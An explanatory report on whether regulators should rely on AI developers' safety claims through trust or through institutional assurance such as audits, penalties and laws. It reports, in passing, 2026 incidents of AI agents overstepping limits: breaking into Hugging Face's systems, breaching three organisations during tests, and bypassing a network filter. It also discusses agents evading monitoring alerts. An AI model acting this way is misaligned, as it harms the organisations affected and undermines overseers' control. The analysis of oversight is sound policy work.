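# Trust and institutional assurance as grounds for relying on AI developers' safety claims

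## What trust, reliance and assurance mean

AI developers regularly make claims about how safe their models and safeguards are, and regulators have to decide on the basis of those claims whether to allow a release, ask for more tests or intervene. A regulator can have two different grounds for believing a developer. It may trust the company, meaning it counts on the company's honesty or good intentions. Or it may believe the claim because institutions support it. Penalties for false statements, structured safety arguments, outside audits and official tests can make a claim credible whichever company makes it. Philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how trust differs from other ways of depending on people. They wrote mostly about shopkeepers, babysitters and doctors, but their distinctions also apply to AI companies with some adjustment.

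### Safety claims and the evidence behind them

The regulator's basic problem is that the developer holds the evidence. The developer runs the model, keeps the logs, designs most of the tests and employs the people who know what went wrong, while the regulator sees only what the company hands over. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the little information that companies make public. They also acknowledged that companies can legitimately withhold some information, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a system. Demanding full publication therefore won't solve the problem.

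A safety claim is a developer's statement about what a model can or will do, how well a safeguard works, or how the company itself behaves. That gives four kinds of claim, and 2026 supplies an example of each:

- A capability claim concerns what a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
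- A claim about model behaviour concerns what a model will do when it has room to act. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found in internal tests that its GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report of September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.
- A safeguard claim concerns a protective measure. OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) with the assurance that the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.
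- A claim about company conduct concerns the developer itself. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would pause other training and tool-using work with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A developer's claim that its public model won't help with hacking is easier to check than its claim that a training run has stopped. Anyone with an account can spend an afternoon trying to get hacking help from the model and might find a counterexample, but an account doesn't let them see whether training has stopped.

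As an invented example, suppose a developer tells its regulator, "Our monitoring flags at least 99% of attempts by our internal AI agents to act outside their authorised scope" (the monitoring claim). An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The monitoring is software, possibly another model, that reads what the agents do and raises an alert when one tries to exceed its scope.

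The monitoring claim is a safeguard claim. It means that if the agents overstep 1,000 times, at most ten of those attempts go unflagged. To calculate the percentage, the developer has to count the attempts that the monitoring missed. Since these produced no alerts, the developer has to find them some other way, for instance by staging attempts on purpose or reading through logs by hand. The developer also decides where an agent's scope ends and what counts as an attempt. A regulator can't tell from the 99% figure how the developer made any of these choices.

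### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

To rely on someone or something is to act on the assumption that they will perform as expected, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the weather and chairs as examples of things people rely on. Either can fail the people relying on it, but many philosophers deny that anyone trusts a chair. Reliance doesn't require firm belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event only means planning on the supposition that it will happen. A regulator with serious doubts about the monitoring claim therefore still relies on it if it lets the company keep running its agents on the supposition that the alerts work.

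Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier says it is the other person's goodwill. She imagines a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may keep coming because they have nowhere else to buy. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only insofar as they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. People usually rely partly on motives like fear and profit and partly on goodwill.

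Trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves people open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down. Baier's first approximation is that trust is accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but that the truster does not expect. Being vulnerable here means that the other party is free to harm you or those you answer for, however likely anyone thinks that harm is.

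Pettit (2004) distinguishes treating someone as reliable from treating them as trustworthy, and gives a careful driver as one example of a person whom others might treat as reliable. Suppose the driver is driving a bus. A passenger is confident that he will follow the route and stop at red lights because he has done so every day this year, his employer would sack him otherwise, and he wants to get home safely too. She is relying on him without trusting him, since she need not suppose that he cares about her or knows she is on board. She is still vulnerable, whether or not she thinks about it, because he could kill her. A regulator might depend on a developer in much the same way, confident of good performance and completely exposed if that confidence is wrong.

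Russell Hardin, a political theorist, had a rival account of the extra factor. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes a passage from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) in which he says that I trust you because you value continuing our relationship, and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. My interests are "encapsulated" in yours, and no affection is necessary. This account seems to fit regulation well, because a developer that will return with another model in a few months has a strong reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

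Critics think that Hardin has described something other than trust. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, reports Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this kind collapses into knowledge of the other party and power over it, though Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves many of their interests, but he can ignore any interest if they won't notice the neglect. The women can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he treats them well.

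That counterexample matters for the monitoring claim. Suppose the true rate is 95% and nobody outside the company is ever likely to find out. The developer can then overstate the rate and still keep its good relationship with the regulator. The kind of interest Hardin describes protects the regulator only against misstatements it could discover, and the question of trust arose because it can discover few of them.

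Defining trust as reliance on goodwill also has problems. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel anything for them, and a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore replace goodwill with moral integrity. That seems to fit companies better, because a regulator needs a developer to report a bad test result even when it could hide it, and the developer's feelings matter little. Interpersonal trust, then, is reliance on another's goodwill or integrity, and it leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal.

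Checking therefore conflicts with trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. A regulator that reads every log, for example, is not trusting the developer about the logs. This is ordinary diligence for a public authority, though it would be an insult between friends.

### Assurance and system trust

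The bus passenger's confidence in the driver was what the social psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi called "assurance" in their 1994 comparison of Japan and the United States. They used the word for an expectation based on a reading of the partner's incentives, and kept "trust" for one based on the partner's goodwill. For example, two people who will be trading with each other for the next twenty years can behave impeccably even if neither thinks well of the other. *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games*, a 2018 paper on cross-cultural cooperation, summarises the Yamagishis' idea by describing Japanese society as high in assurance, which belongs to relationships with high social certainty and an expectation of repeated dealings. The paper calls this "assurance-based trust", which somewhat blurs the Yamagishis' distinction.

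Assurance in the wider sense means any grounds for expecting good performance that come from incentives, checks or evidence rather than from the other party's character. A heavy fine for false reporting would give a regulator some assurance about the monitoring claim, and so would an outside team that staged its own attempts and counted the alerts.

Cheshire (2011), in *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?*, warned against relying too heavily on security and assurance structures to replace interpersonal trust online. He saw both promise and danger in them, and a choice between building them to limit ambiguity and letting trust emerge in the presence of risk. His warning is persuasive where the stakes are small, since strangers on an auction site can find out who keeps their word by losing a few pounds now and then. It is much less persuasive for a regulator of AI agents, which would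 learn whom to trust through losses that could be very large.

Sociologists instead asked how anyone manages in a society full of people and machinery they know nothing about. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, complained that trust had never been a topic of mainstream sociology, and proposed separating it from confidence. *Trust and risk giddens and luhmann* (2017), a blog post on the two theorists, explains the difference. Someone who does not consider alternatives has confidence, and blames others when things go wrong. Someone who sees the alternatives and the risk, such as a buyer who goes by a firm's reputation, trusts, and has to accept part of the blame.

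In these terms, a regulator that accepts the monitoring claim has more than mere confidence, because it knows it could have refused the claim or asked for more. Most members of the public never had that choice, and they will blame others, particularly the regulator, if the agents do damage.

Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), treated trust as a particular kind of confidence rather than something separate from it. In modern life, he argued, people place much of this trust in "expert systems", bodies of technical knowledge that lay people depend on but cannot evaluate. For example, people climb the stairs of a house without knowing anything about the builder or the building code. They trust that the body of knowledge behind its construction works, though they may never meet anyone who has that knowledge.

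Luhmann's related notion of system trust is confidence in an institution or procedure, which people can hold without knowing or judging anyone inside it. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, give the examples of a customer who buys an appliance from a salesperson she has never met because the manufacturer offers a warranty, and of people who sell houses to strangers because the state will enforce the contract if necessary. An emotional bond protects personal trust, because a betrayal would hurt both sides, but system trust largely lacks that bond.

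System trust is an attitude that people have towards an institution, while assurance is what the institution supplies, which may or may not justify that attitude. For the customer in the shop, system trust is her ease in handing money to a stranger, and the assurance is the warranty, together with whatever would force the manufacturer to honour it. If the manufacturer has quietly stopped honouring warranties, she'll feel just as comfortable as before, because, on Luhmann's account, the appearance that "everything seems in proper order" is what activates system trust.

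Brundage and colleagues observed that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of its publicity about safety. They added in a footnote that recent airline crashes were a reminder that even seemingly robust arrangements of this kind are imperfect. The passengers on those flights presumably had system trust even though the assurance behind it was flawed.

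Trust and assurance can diverge in the same way for the monitoring claim. If the claim comes with an audit firm's certificate, a busy official may worry less about it without asking what the firm examined. If the firm examined only whether the company has a written monitoring policy, the official's system trust has risen but the assurance about the 99% figure has barely changed. The reverse can happen when a thorough check provides real assurance but people have little trust in the body that carried it out.

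### Who bears the risk

Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B with some valued thing C. In most everyday cases, C belongs to A or is in A's care, like A's health, reputation or children. When a regulator takes a developer's word for the monitoring claim, C is mostly other people's safety. If an unflagged agent breaks into a hospital's network, officials may lose their jobs and the agency its standing, but the patients are the ones who get hurt.

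A regulator has less right to gamble on trust than someone who bears the risk personally. In what philosophers call therapeutic trust, parents leave a teenager in charge of the house or the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. The parents are risking their own property, but a regulator that gave a developer the benefit of the doubt in the same hope would be risking other people's safety. The patient in Talcott Parsons's classic discussion, which Frederiksen summarises, also risks only herself when she trusts a doctor whose decisions she can't judge, as she must if she wants treatment.

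Cook, introducing the collection *Trust in Society*, notes that many of its contributors assume citizens need regulatory institutions to protect them from the worst effects of misplaced trust. If a regulator accepts a company's claim because its executives seem decent, citizens still depend on trust in those executives, but have less say in whether to give it.

This is a reason to prefer grounds that a citizen who has never met the company could inspect and accept. It doesn't oblige a regulator to reject every claim that falls short of proof. Rejection has downsides for the public too, and Brundage and colleagues worried that unverifiable claims could lead to blind rejection of AI as easily as to blind trust in it.

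### Whether a company can be trusted at all

So far this section has treated the developer as a person, but it is a company. A company can't feel hurt by a betrayal, its staff change, and a new board can drop a policy that everyone there sincerely meant to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in groups or institutions only if it shares important features with trust between people. Companies probably don't meet that condition if Baier's notion of goodwill is read strictly.

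People in business talk about trusting other firms. Sako and Helper (1996), in *Determinants of Trust in Supplier Relations*, surveyed just over 1,000 car-parts suppliers in Japan and the United States and distinguished three things that one firm might trust another for: keeping to contracts, being competent, and showing goodwill. The survey suggests that managers find the idea of a firm's goodwill usable, and that they can count on a partner's competence without counting on its goodwill. It can't settle whether a firm really has goodwill.

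A 2024 doctoral thesis by Clark gives an account of trustworthiness that doesn't depend on companies having feelings. Clark holds that reliance dominates our dealings with businesses, and that the relevant trustworthiness is responsiveness to the obligation that arises when someone offers her own reliability as a reason to others. This account suits safety claims well, because a developer that presents the monitoring claim to a regulator is inviting the regulator to depend on it. If the company knew the number was wrong, the regulator has stronger grounds for complaint than Kant's neighbours did, whether or not companies have emotions. Trust in a company can then mean reliance on its integrity, meaning the people and habits inside it that lead it to treat such an invitation as binding. This trust is more fragile than trust in a person, because a reorganisation can end it.

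### Trustworthiness as a supply of evidence

Brundage and colleagues define trust mostly without reference to a developer's character. In their report, trusting a developer means gaining confidence in the reliability of its claims from evidence about those claims or related ones. A developer is "trustworthy" if it routinely provides sufficient evidence for the claims it makes. The report calls for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments, even if certainty isn't possible.

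Their sample claims differ in how falsifiable they are. One is a promise to follow data usage protocols that the company has specified, and an auditor could catch a breach. Another is "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", and it is hard to think of any record that the company would accept as refuting it. The monitoring claim is falsifiable in the same way as the data protocols claim, because it names a rate, and a much lower rate in a run of staged attempts would count heavily against it.

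This redefinition is attractive to a regulator because it lets the regulator examine documents and tests instead of motives. It also brings the meaning of "trustworthy" much closer to assurance. A developer with no goodwill would count as trustworthy if it always produced good evidence, even if it did so only because the law required it. Baier would say that the regulator could rely on such a developer without trusting it.

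The report acknowledges much of what the definition leaves out. It says that making verifiable claims is only part of trustworthy development, and that a developer's values, its willingness to involve the communities it affects and the recourse it gives them also matter. It adds that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification alone would not align a company's incentives with the public interest. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a shorter follow-up by Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), concedes that trust in people and institutions also depends on motives and integrity, and that the mechanisms it proposes mostly don't address concerns about motives.

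A further gap comes less from values than from selection. A developer chooses which claims to make, so it could build a spotless record by claiming only what it can easily document. It also chooses the evidence. To support the monitoring claim, it might hand over a long and accurate file of staged attempts, 99 in every 100 of them flagged. The file can't show whether the staged attempts resemble what the agents do on a normal working day, or whether an earlier round of tests with worse results was left out, though the people who compiled it know.

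## Relying on the developer's word

A regulator that accepts the monitoring claim on trust needs some reason to think the developer reports honestly when nobody can check. Officials usually judge this from how the company's earlier statements turned out, what it says it values, how its staff deal with them from week to week, and how much bad news it volunteers. This evidence is about the company and bears only indirectly on the 99% figure. It helps only if companies that look good in these ways report more truthfully than others.

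### How trust could produce reliable conduct

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), which his later article about trust and the Internet draws on, Pettit gives three reasons to expect people to honour the trust others place in them: they may be loyal, virtuous or prudent. A loyal person cares about the one who relies on her, or about a cause they share. A virtuous person would think it wrong to let anyone down. A prudent person wants the relationship to continue and can see that cheating would end it.

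Any of these motives could operate inside an AI company. Members of a safety team may feel loyal to officials they have worked with for years. The head of evaluations might resign rather than approve a number she thought was wrong. The company as a whole wants the regulator to believe it next time, which is the kind of prudence Hardin described and is just as weak where nobody can check the company's claims.

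To count on any of these traits, the regulator needs evidence that the developer has it. Pettit describes another mechanism that works without such evidence. Most people want others to think well of them. When an official openly relies on an engineer's word, she shows him, and anyone watching, that she thinks he is honest. He enjoys that good opinion and would lose it by deceiving her, so her trust gives him a new reason to be truthful. Pettit calls this trait trust-responsiveness. He calls trust cunning because it gets good conduct out of a desire for approval, which is not an especially admirable motive.

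Between two people, wanting the other's respect is a plausible motive for honesty, but it weakens in a large company. An engineer who wants an official's respect may have no say in what the company files. The executives who do have a say also want the respect of investors and customers, who may care more about the release date. More fundamentally, the official's opinion of the company depends on what she believes, so an overstatement she doesn't detect won't lower it, while the truth might. Wanting her respect is therefore a motive to appear reliable, and actual honesty still depends on the engineer's conscience.

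Pettit doubts that people who know each other only online have good opportunities to build trust, and officials who only exchange documents with a company's legal department are not much better placed. Regular contact makes trust easier to build, but it can also make officials reluctant to ask awkward questions of people they like.

### The case for extending trust

Regulators still have a good practical reason to extend some trust, because rules and tests cover only the risks someone has already thought of, and in AI the tests often don't settle even those. Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic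 supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

An AI company's own engineers will often be the first to notice that something is odd. The regulator hears about it early only if the engineers feel able to mention it. If the company expects every remark to end up in an enforcement file, it will probably send everything through its lawyers.

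There is some evidence from Australian nursing homes that trust pays off for a regulator. Braithwaite and Makkai (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, asked whether the businesses that inspectors trust abuse that trust or repay it. They drew on government inspections of 410 homes in 1987 and on interviews with the homes' directors. Compliance with the standards for quality of care improved after inspections in which managers believed that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai concluded that trust builds goodwill and helps managers adopt the regulator's aims as their own. They recommended that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and escalate to punishment when a business abuses it. (Braithwaite later proposed combining trust with built-in distrust.)

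The direction of cause is unclear. The study also found that inspectors behaved more distrustfully towards homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. Inspectors may therefore have been suspicious of some homes because those homes were already getting worse. The homes' later results would then look like the effect of the inspectors' attitude even if it had made no difference.

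A bigger limit here is that the inspectors still visited the homes and judged the care for themselves. They showed trust in how they treated the managers during those visits. The study therefore supports treating companies with respect during checks, but it doesn't support accepting a company's figures in place of checks, which is what a regulator does if it takes the monitoring claim on trust.

Nursing homes also differ from frontier AI developers in ways that matter for a strategy of trusting first. A regulator with 410 homes can compare them and learn what a normal record looks like, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If a home abuses an inspector's trust, some residents suffer, and the inspector may catch it on the next visit. A developer's first abuse of trust could do far more damage before the regulator has had any chance to escalate. A home can also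 usually take an extra month to improve its care without falling behind its competitors, while a developer that delays to improve safety might lose ground.

The idea extends beyond small businesses. Gunningham (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, studied mine safety in New South Wales, where the industry is hazardous and includes large companies. The paper suggests that trust between regulator and company may substantially influence how constructive the outcomes are. Mining is a closer parallel for AI companies, although mine inspectors can examine a site in person and regulators may have no equivalent way to check an AI developer's claims.

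### Does checking drive out goodwill?

Pettit's mechanism makes it harder to combine trust with thorough checks. People get credit for behaving well only if they could have behaved badly. Pettit, writing about the design of institutions, warned that heavy surveillance and sanctions can destroy the chance to earn that credit, because onlookers attribute good conduct to fear of the penalties. People under heavy surveillance also take it as a sign that nobody thinks well of them, so they have no good opinion to protect. If he is right, a regulator that staged its own attempts to test the monitoring claim might get a more reliable figure but lose some of the developer's willingness to help.

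The economists Falk and Kosfeld tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either set a minimum or leave him free to choose. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 points if left free and 17.5 if controlled. The gap was wider with a minimum of 5, at about 25 against 12, and almost disappeared with a minimum of 20. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum worked worst because it offended generous agents and got very little from selfish ones.

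The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. When Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums on 476 subjects, they mostly found hidden costs too small to seriously undermine the benefit of control.

Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, looked at what happens after enforcement ends. He had 101 students act as clients in an online market, each with 10 points a round to spend on hiring an agent at one point an hour. Good work returned three points an hour and bad work half a point. Some clients had a contract that gave any agent who did bad work a 90% chance of a 10-point penalty. Others could see agents' ratings from past clients, others dealt with the same agent every time, and the rest had no protection. The agents were a computer program that always did good work.

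While the contracts were in force, clients hired agents for nearly the full 10 hours. Those with no protection spent only 30 to 40% of their points. After eight rounds, Kuwabara moved everyone to a market without enforcement. Clients who had used contracts then trusted less than those who had never had protection, while clients who had used ratings hired for about 1.6 hours more than the unprotected group. He argues that people need to face some risk to learn that others are honest, and that contracts had removed nearly all of it.

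A regulator is more interested in how the agents behave, and the result for agents is weaker. When Kuwabara put 83 other students in the agent's role, those whose contracts had ended gave slightly worse service than those who had never been under enforcement, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two further experiments, he cut the contract's enforcement rate to 50% so that contracts and ratings produced similar cooperation while they were in place. Afterwards, the students who had used ratings were still more trusting and more trustworthy than those who had used contracts.

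These experiments are less relevant to safety regulation than they might seem. Falk and Kosfeld measured generosity, or how much an agent gives beyond what he has to. Neither game let agents file a false report, because the other player learned from the payoff what the agent had done. A regulator mainly needs the developer to report a true figure, even if grudgingly. In Kuwabara's market, the damage appeared only after enforcement stopped, so a regulator that plans to keep checking has little reason to worry about it unless a new government cuts its powers or budget.

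How a regulator imposes control probably matters too. The agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game knew that their own principal had chosen to restrict them, so they naturally took it personally. A developer can infer little about what officials think of it from a test that every developer has to undergo.

The objection still has some force for information nobody has asked for. An engineer may have a hunch that the agents behave differently at night, when fewer people are watching. Sharing it is discretionary, much as the extra points were in the laboratory. A regulator could test the 99% figure with little risk to goodwill but still do harm by treating each volunteered worry as an admission of guilt.

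### Promises and disclosures in 2026

The developers' recent record is a harder test of trust than a game students play for points. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and included a commitment to pause. The news site Firstpost described this commitment as a requirement to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. The new version dropped that requirement. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor report of February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

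Anthropic's post gives three reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than expected, so the company often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. And some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a think tank that judged security against the most capable state attackers to be not currently possible and thought it would probably need help from the national security community. The post doesn't mention the pledge to pause, but Anthropic addressed it in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

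In place of hard commitments, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its own progress openly. This relies almost entirely on Pettit's mechanism, since the main thing holding the company to the goals is how it would look if it missed them. Kuwabara's ratings worked in a similar way, although his agents, unlike Anthropic, didn't rate themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the whole episode as a matter of trust. He thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments about releasing models, and adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

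None of this proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith, either by making a pledge it never intended to keep or by hiding that it had stopped keeping it. Anthropic announced the rewrite and published the new text. It also says it always planned the policy as a living document, so a careful reader had some warning.

The three reasons don't excuse the change equally, however. Anthropic learned that the thresholds were ambiguous when it tried to apply them. Competition is different, because a promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close behind, which was also when outsiders most needed it. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that one company couldn't achieve some of the safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it mattered. The later stages of its promise therefore depended on help from others, which didn't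 come.

A regulator that had planned around the pause lost just as much whether or not Anthropic was sincere, but Anthropic's sincerity should affect what the regulator believes next. If a company is caught lying about its intentions, officials have reason to doubt its test results too. If it openly drops a promise under pressure, they have reason to doubt what it says about its future conduct, especially conduct that goes against its own interests, but much less reason to doubt what it says about facts.

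The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, relies even more openly on the companies' word. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agrees to run internal controls during training and deployment, empower an internal team to verify that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", which is almost exactly the purpose of the monitoring in the invented example.

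Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

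Competition helped undo Anthropic's solo pledge, so the accord, which all the main American rivals share, should be easier for each company to keep. But each company has to trust the other five, and none of them faces a penalty for quietly doing less. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. The accord is barely a week old and can't yet add much to anyone's track record. Nor can September's promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

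Disclosed incidents seem to be better evidence of character, because a developer risks harming itself by admitting a failure. The nursing-home research supports this up to a point. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994), a study of compliance in 410 Australian homes, found that good homes were typically open and poor ones typically weren't, and that a free flow of information helped inspections improve care. However, those inspectors could compare what staff told them with what they saw for themselves, and could often tell when someone was covering up. A regulator that sees only what the developer discloses can't judge how open the developer is being.

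How much a disclosure reveals about a company's character also depends on whether the company could have kept quiet. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's account was useful, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and staying silent would have been risky. OpenAI deserves more credit for reporting in September that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, because outsiders were unlikely to discover this themselves.

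Anthropic's disclosure is harder to interpret. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The delay could come from slow detection or slow reporting, and outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them which. The announcement also came two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, when every developer had reason to expect questions.

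Counting disclosures doesn't help much in comparing developers. A company that reports four incidents may have more accidents than a company that reports one, or it may have better detection or more honest managers. For the monitoring claim, even a complete list of missed attempts wouldn't give the miss rate unless the company also disclosed the total number of attempts.

The monitoring claim describes the present, so competition can't overtake it as it overtook the promise to pause, but the claim can go out of date. Suppose the developer honestly measured 99% in the spring, then moved its agents in the summer to a more capable model that is better at avoiding the alerts. The regulator is still relying on the spring figure. Nobody has lied at this point, and perhaps nobody at the company has thought about the old figure. Bad faith begins when someone there learns that the rate has dropped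 and decides not to tell the regulator.

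## Penalties for false safety claims

Suppose a developer learns that its monitoring now flags only 95% of attempts. If the fine for a false statement to the regulator is large enough, the company has a reason to correct its claim even if nobody there feels loyal to the officials or ashamed of misleading them. A regulator that knows this can believe the claim without assuming the company has goodwill. Similarly, the bus passenger counted on the driver partly because his employer would sack him for running red lights.

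### When a lie doesn't pay

A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth if the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain. This condition is pF > G, where p is the chance that the regulator detects a false claim and successfully imposes a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by lying.

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €50 billion, and the law allows a fine of 3%, or €1.5 billion. If the probability of being fined for a false claim, p, is 0.1, the expected penalty is €150 million. If lying avoids a release delay that would cost €500 million, the developer gains €350 million on average. Lying loses money on average only if p exceeds one third (500 divided by 1,500). Lawmakers could raise the fine instead of increasing p, but with p at 0.1 the fine would have to exceed €5 billion, a tenth of the company's turnover.

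p is easy to overestimate because three things must happen before a company pays the full fine. Someone has to notice that the claim is false, the regulator has to prove it, and officials have to be willing to impose the full fine on a company that may be very important to the economy. If each has an even chance, p is one in eight.

The gain from a false safety claim (G) is largest when a rival is about to release a better model, so a fine that deters lying in an ordinary year may be too small in a close race.

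Treating the company as a single decision-maker is another simplification in the formula. An executive whose bonus depends on the release, and who expects to work elsewhere before any court decides, may gain from a lie that costs the shareholders far more. However, F can include more than the fine. Customers and investors might leave a company after a court found that it had lied about safety, and that could cost the company more than the fine.

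Even a rough estimate is useful to a regulator. Officials can work out p, F and G from the statute, the company's accounts and their own enforcement record. A citizen who has never met the executives could check the reasoning.

### What the claim is worth as evidence

Suppose the regulator thinks the monitoring claim has a 0.6 probability of being true before hearing from the developer. If developers always make the claim, whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 0.6 after the regulator hears it.

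Now suppose that penalties stop every lie, so no developer makes the claim if its own tests contradict it. The tests miss 30% of failures. For simplicity, assume that a developer whose monitoring reaches 99% always passes its own tests and makes the claim.

Out of 100 such developers, 60 have monitoring that works as described and 40 don't. Of those 40, 28 discover the problem and don't make the claim, while the other 12 pass their tests and make it in good faith. The regulator hears the claim from 72 developers, and 60 of them are right. The probability that the claim is true therefore rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 0.83.

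Once the fine is large enough to deter all lies, the remaining doubt comes from honest error, and multiplying the fine by ten wouldn't reduce it. Punishing errors as well might help by making developers test more carefully, but it would also punish a company that tested well and was unlucky. That company might then stop giving figures.

Partial deterrence helps much less. If penalties stop only half of the lies, 14 of the 28 developers that know about their problem still make the claim. The regulator then hears the claim from 86 developers, and the probability that it is true is only about 0.70. The regulator can't tell the 12 honest mistakes from the 14 lies.

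### The laws on false safety statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the nation's first law regulating developers of frontier AI models, according to *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block. The law requires companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* explains.

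SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It would therefore not penalize those of the 12 mistaken developers that had tested with reasonable care.

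It is less clear whether the ban covers the monitoring claim. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company could argue that its claim concerns much smaller lapses. But large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the company's framework relied on the 99% figure.

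The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. If a lie protects a release worth $500 million, the state would have to prove more than 500 violations to make the lie unprofitable, even if detection is certain. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general can similarly sue a large developer for false statements and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

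The European Union's fines are much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, and refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

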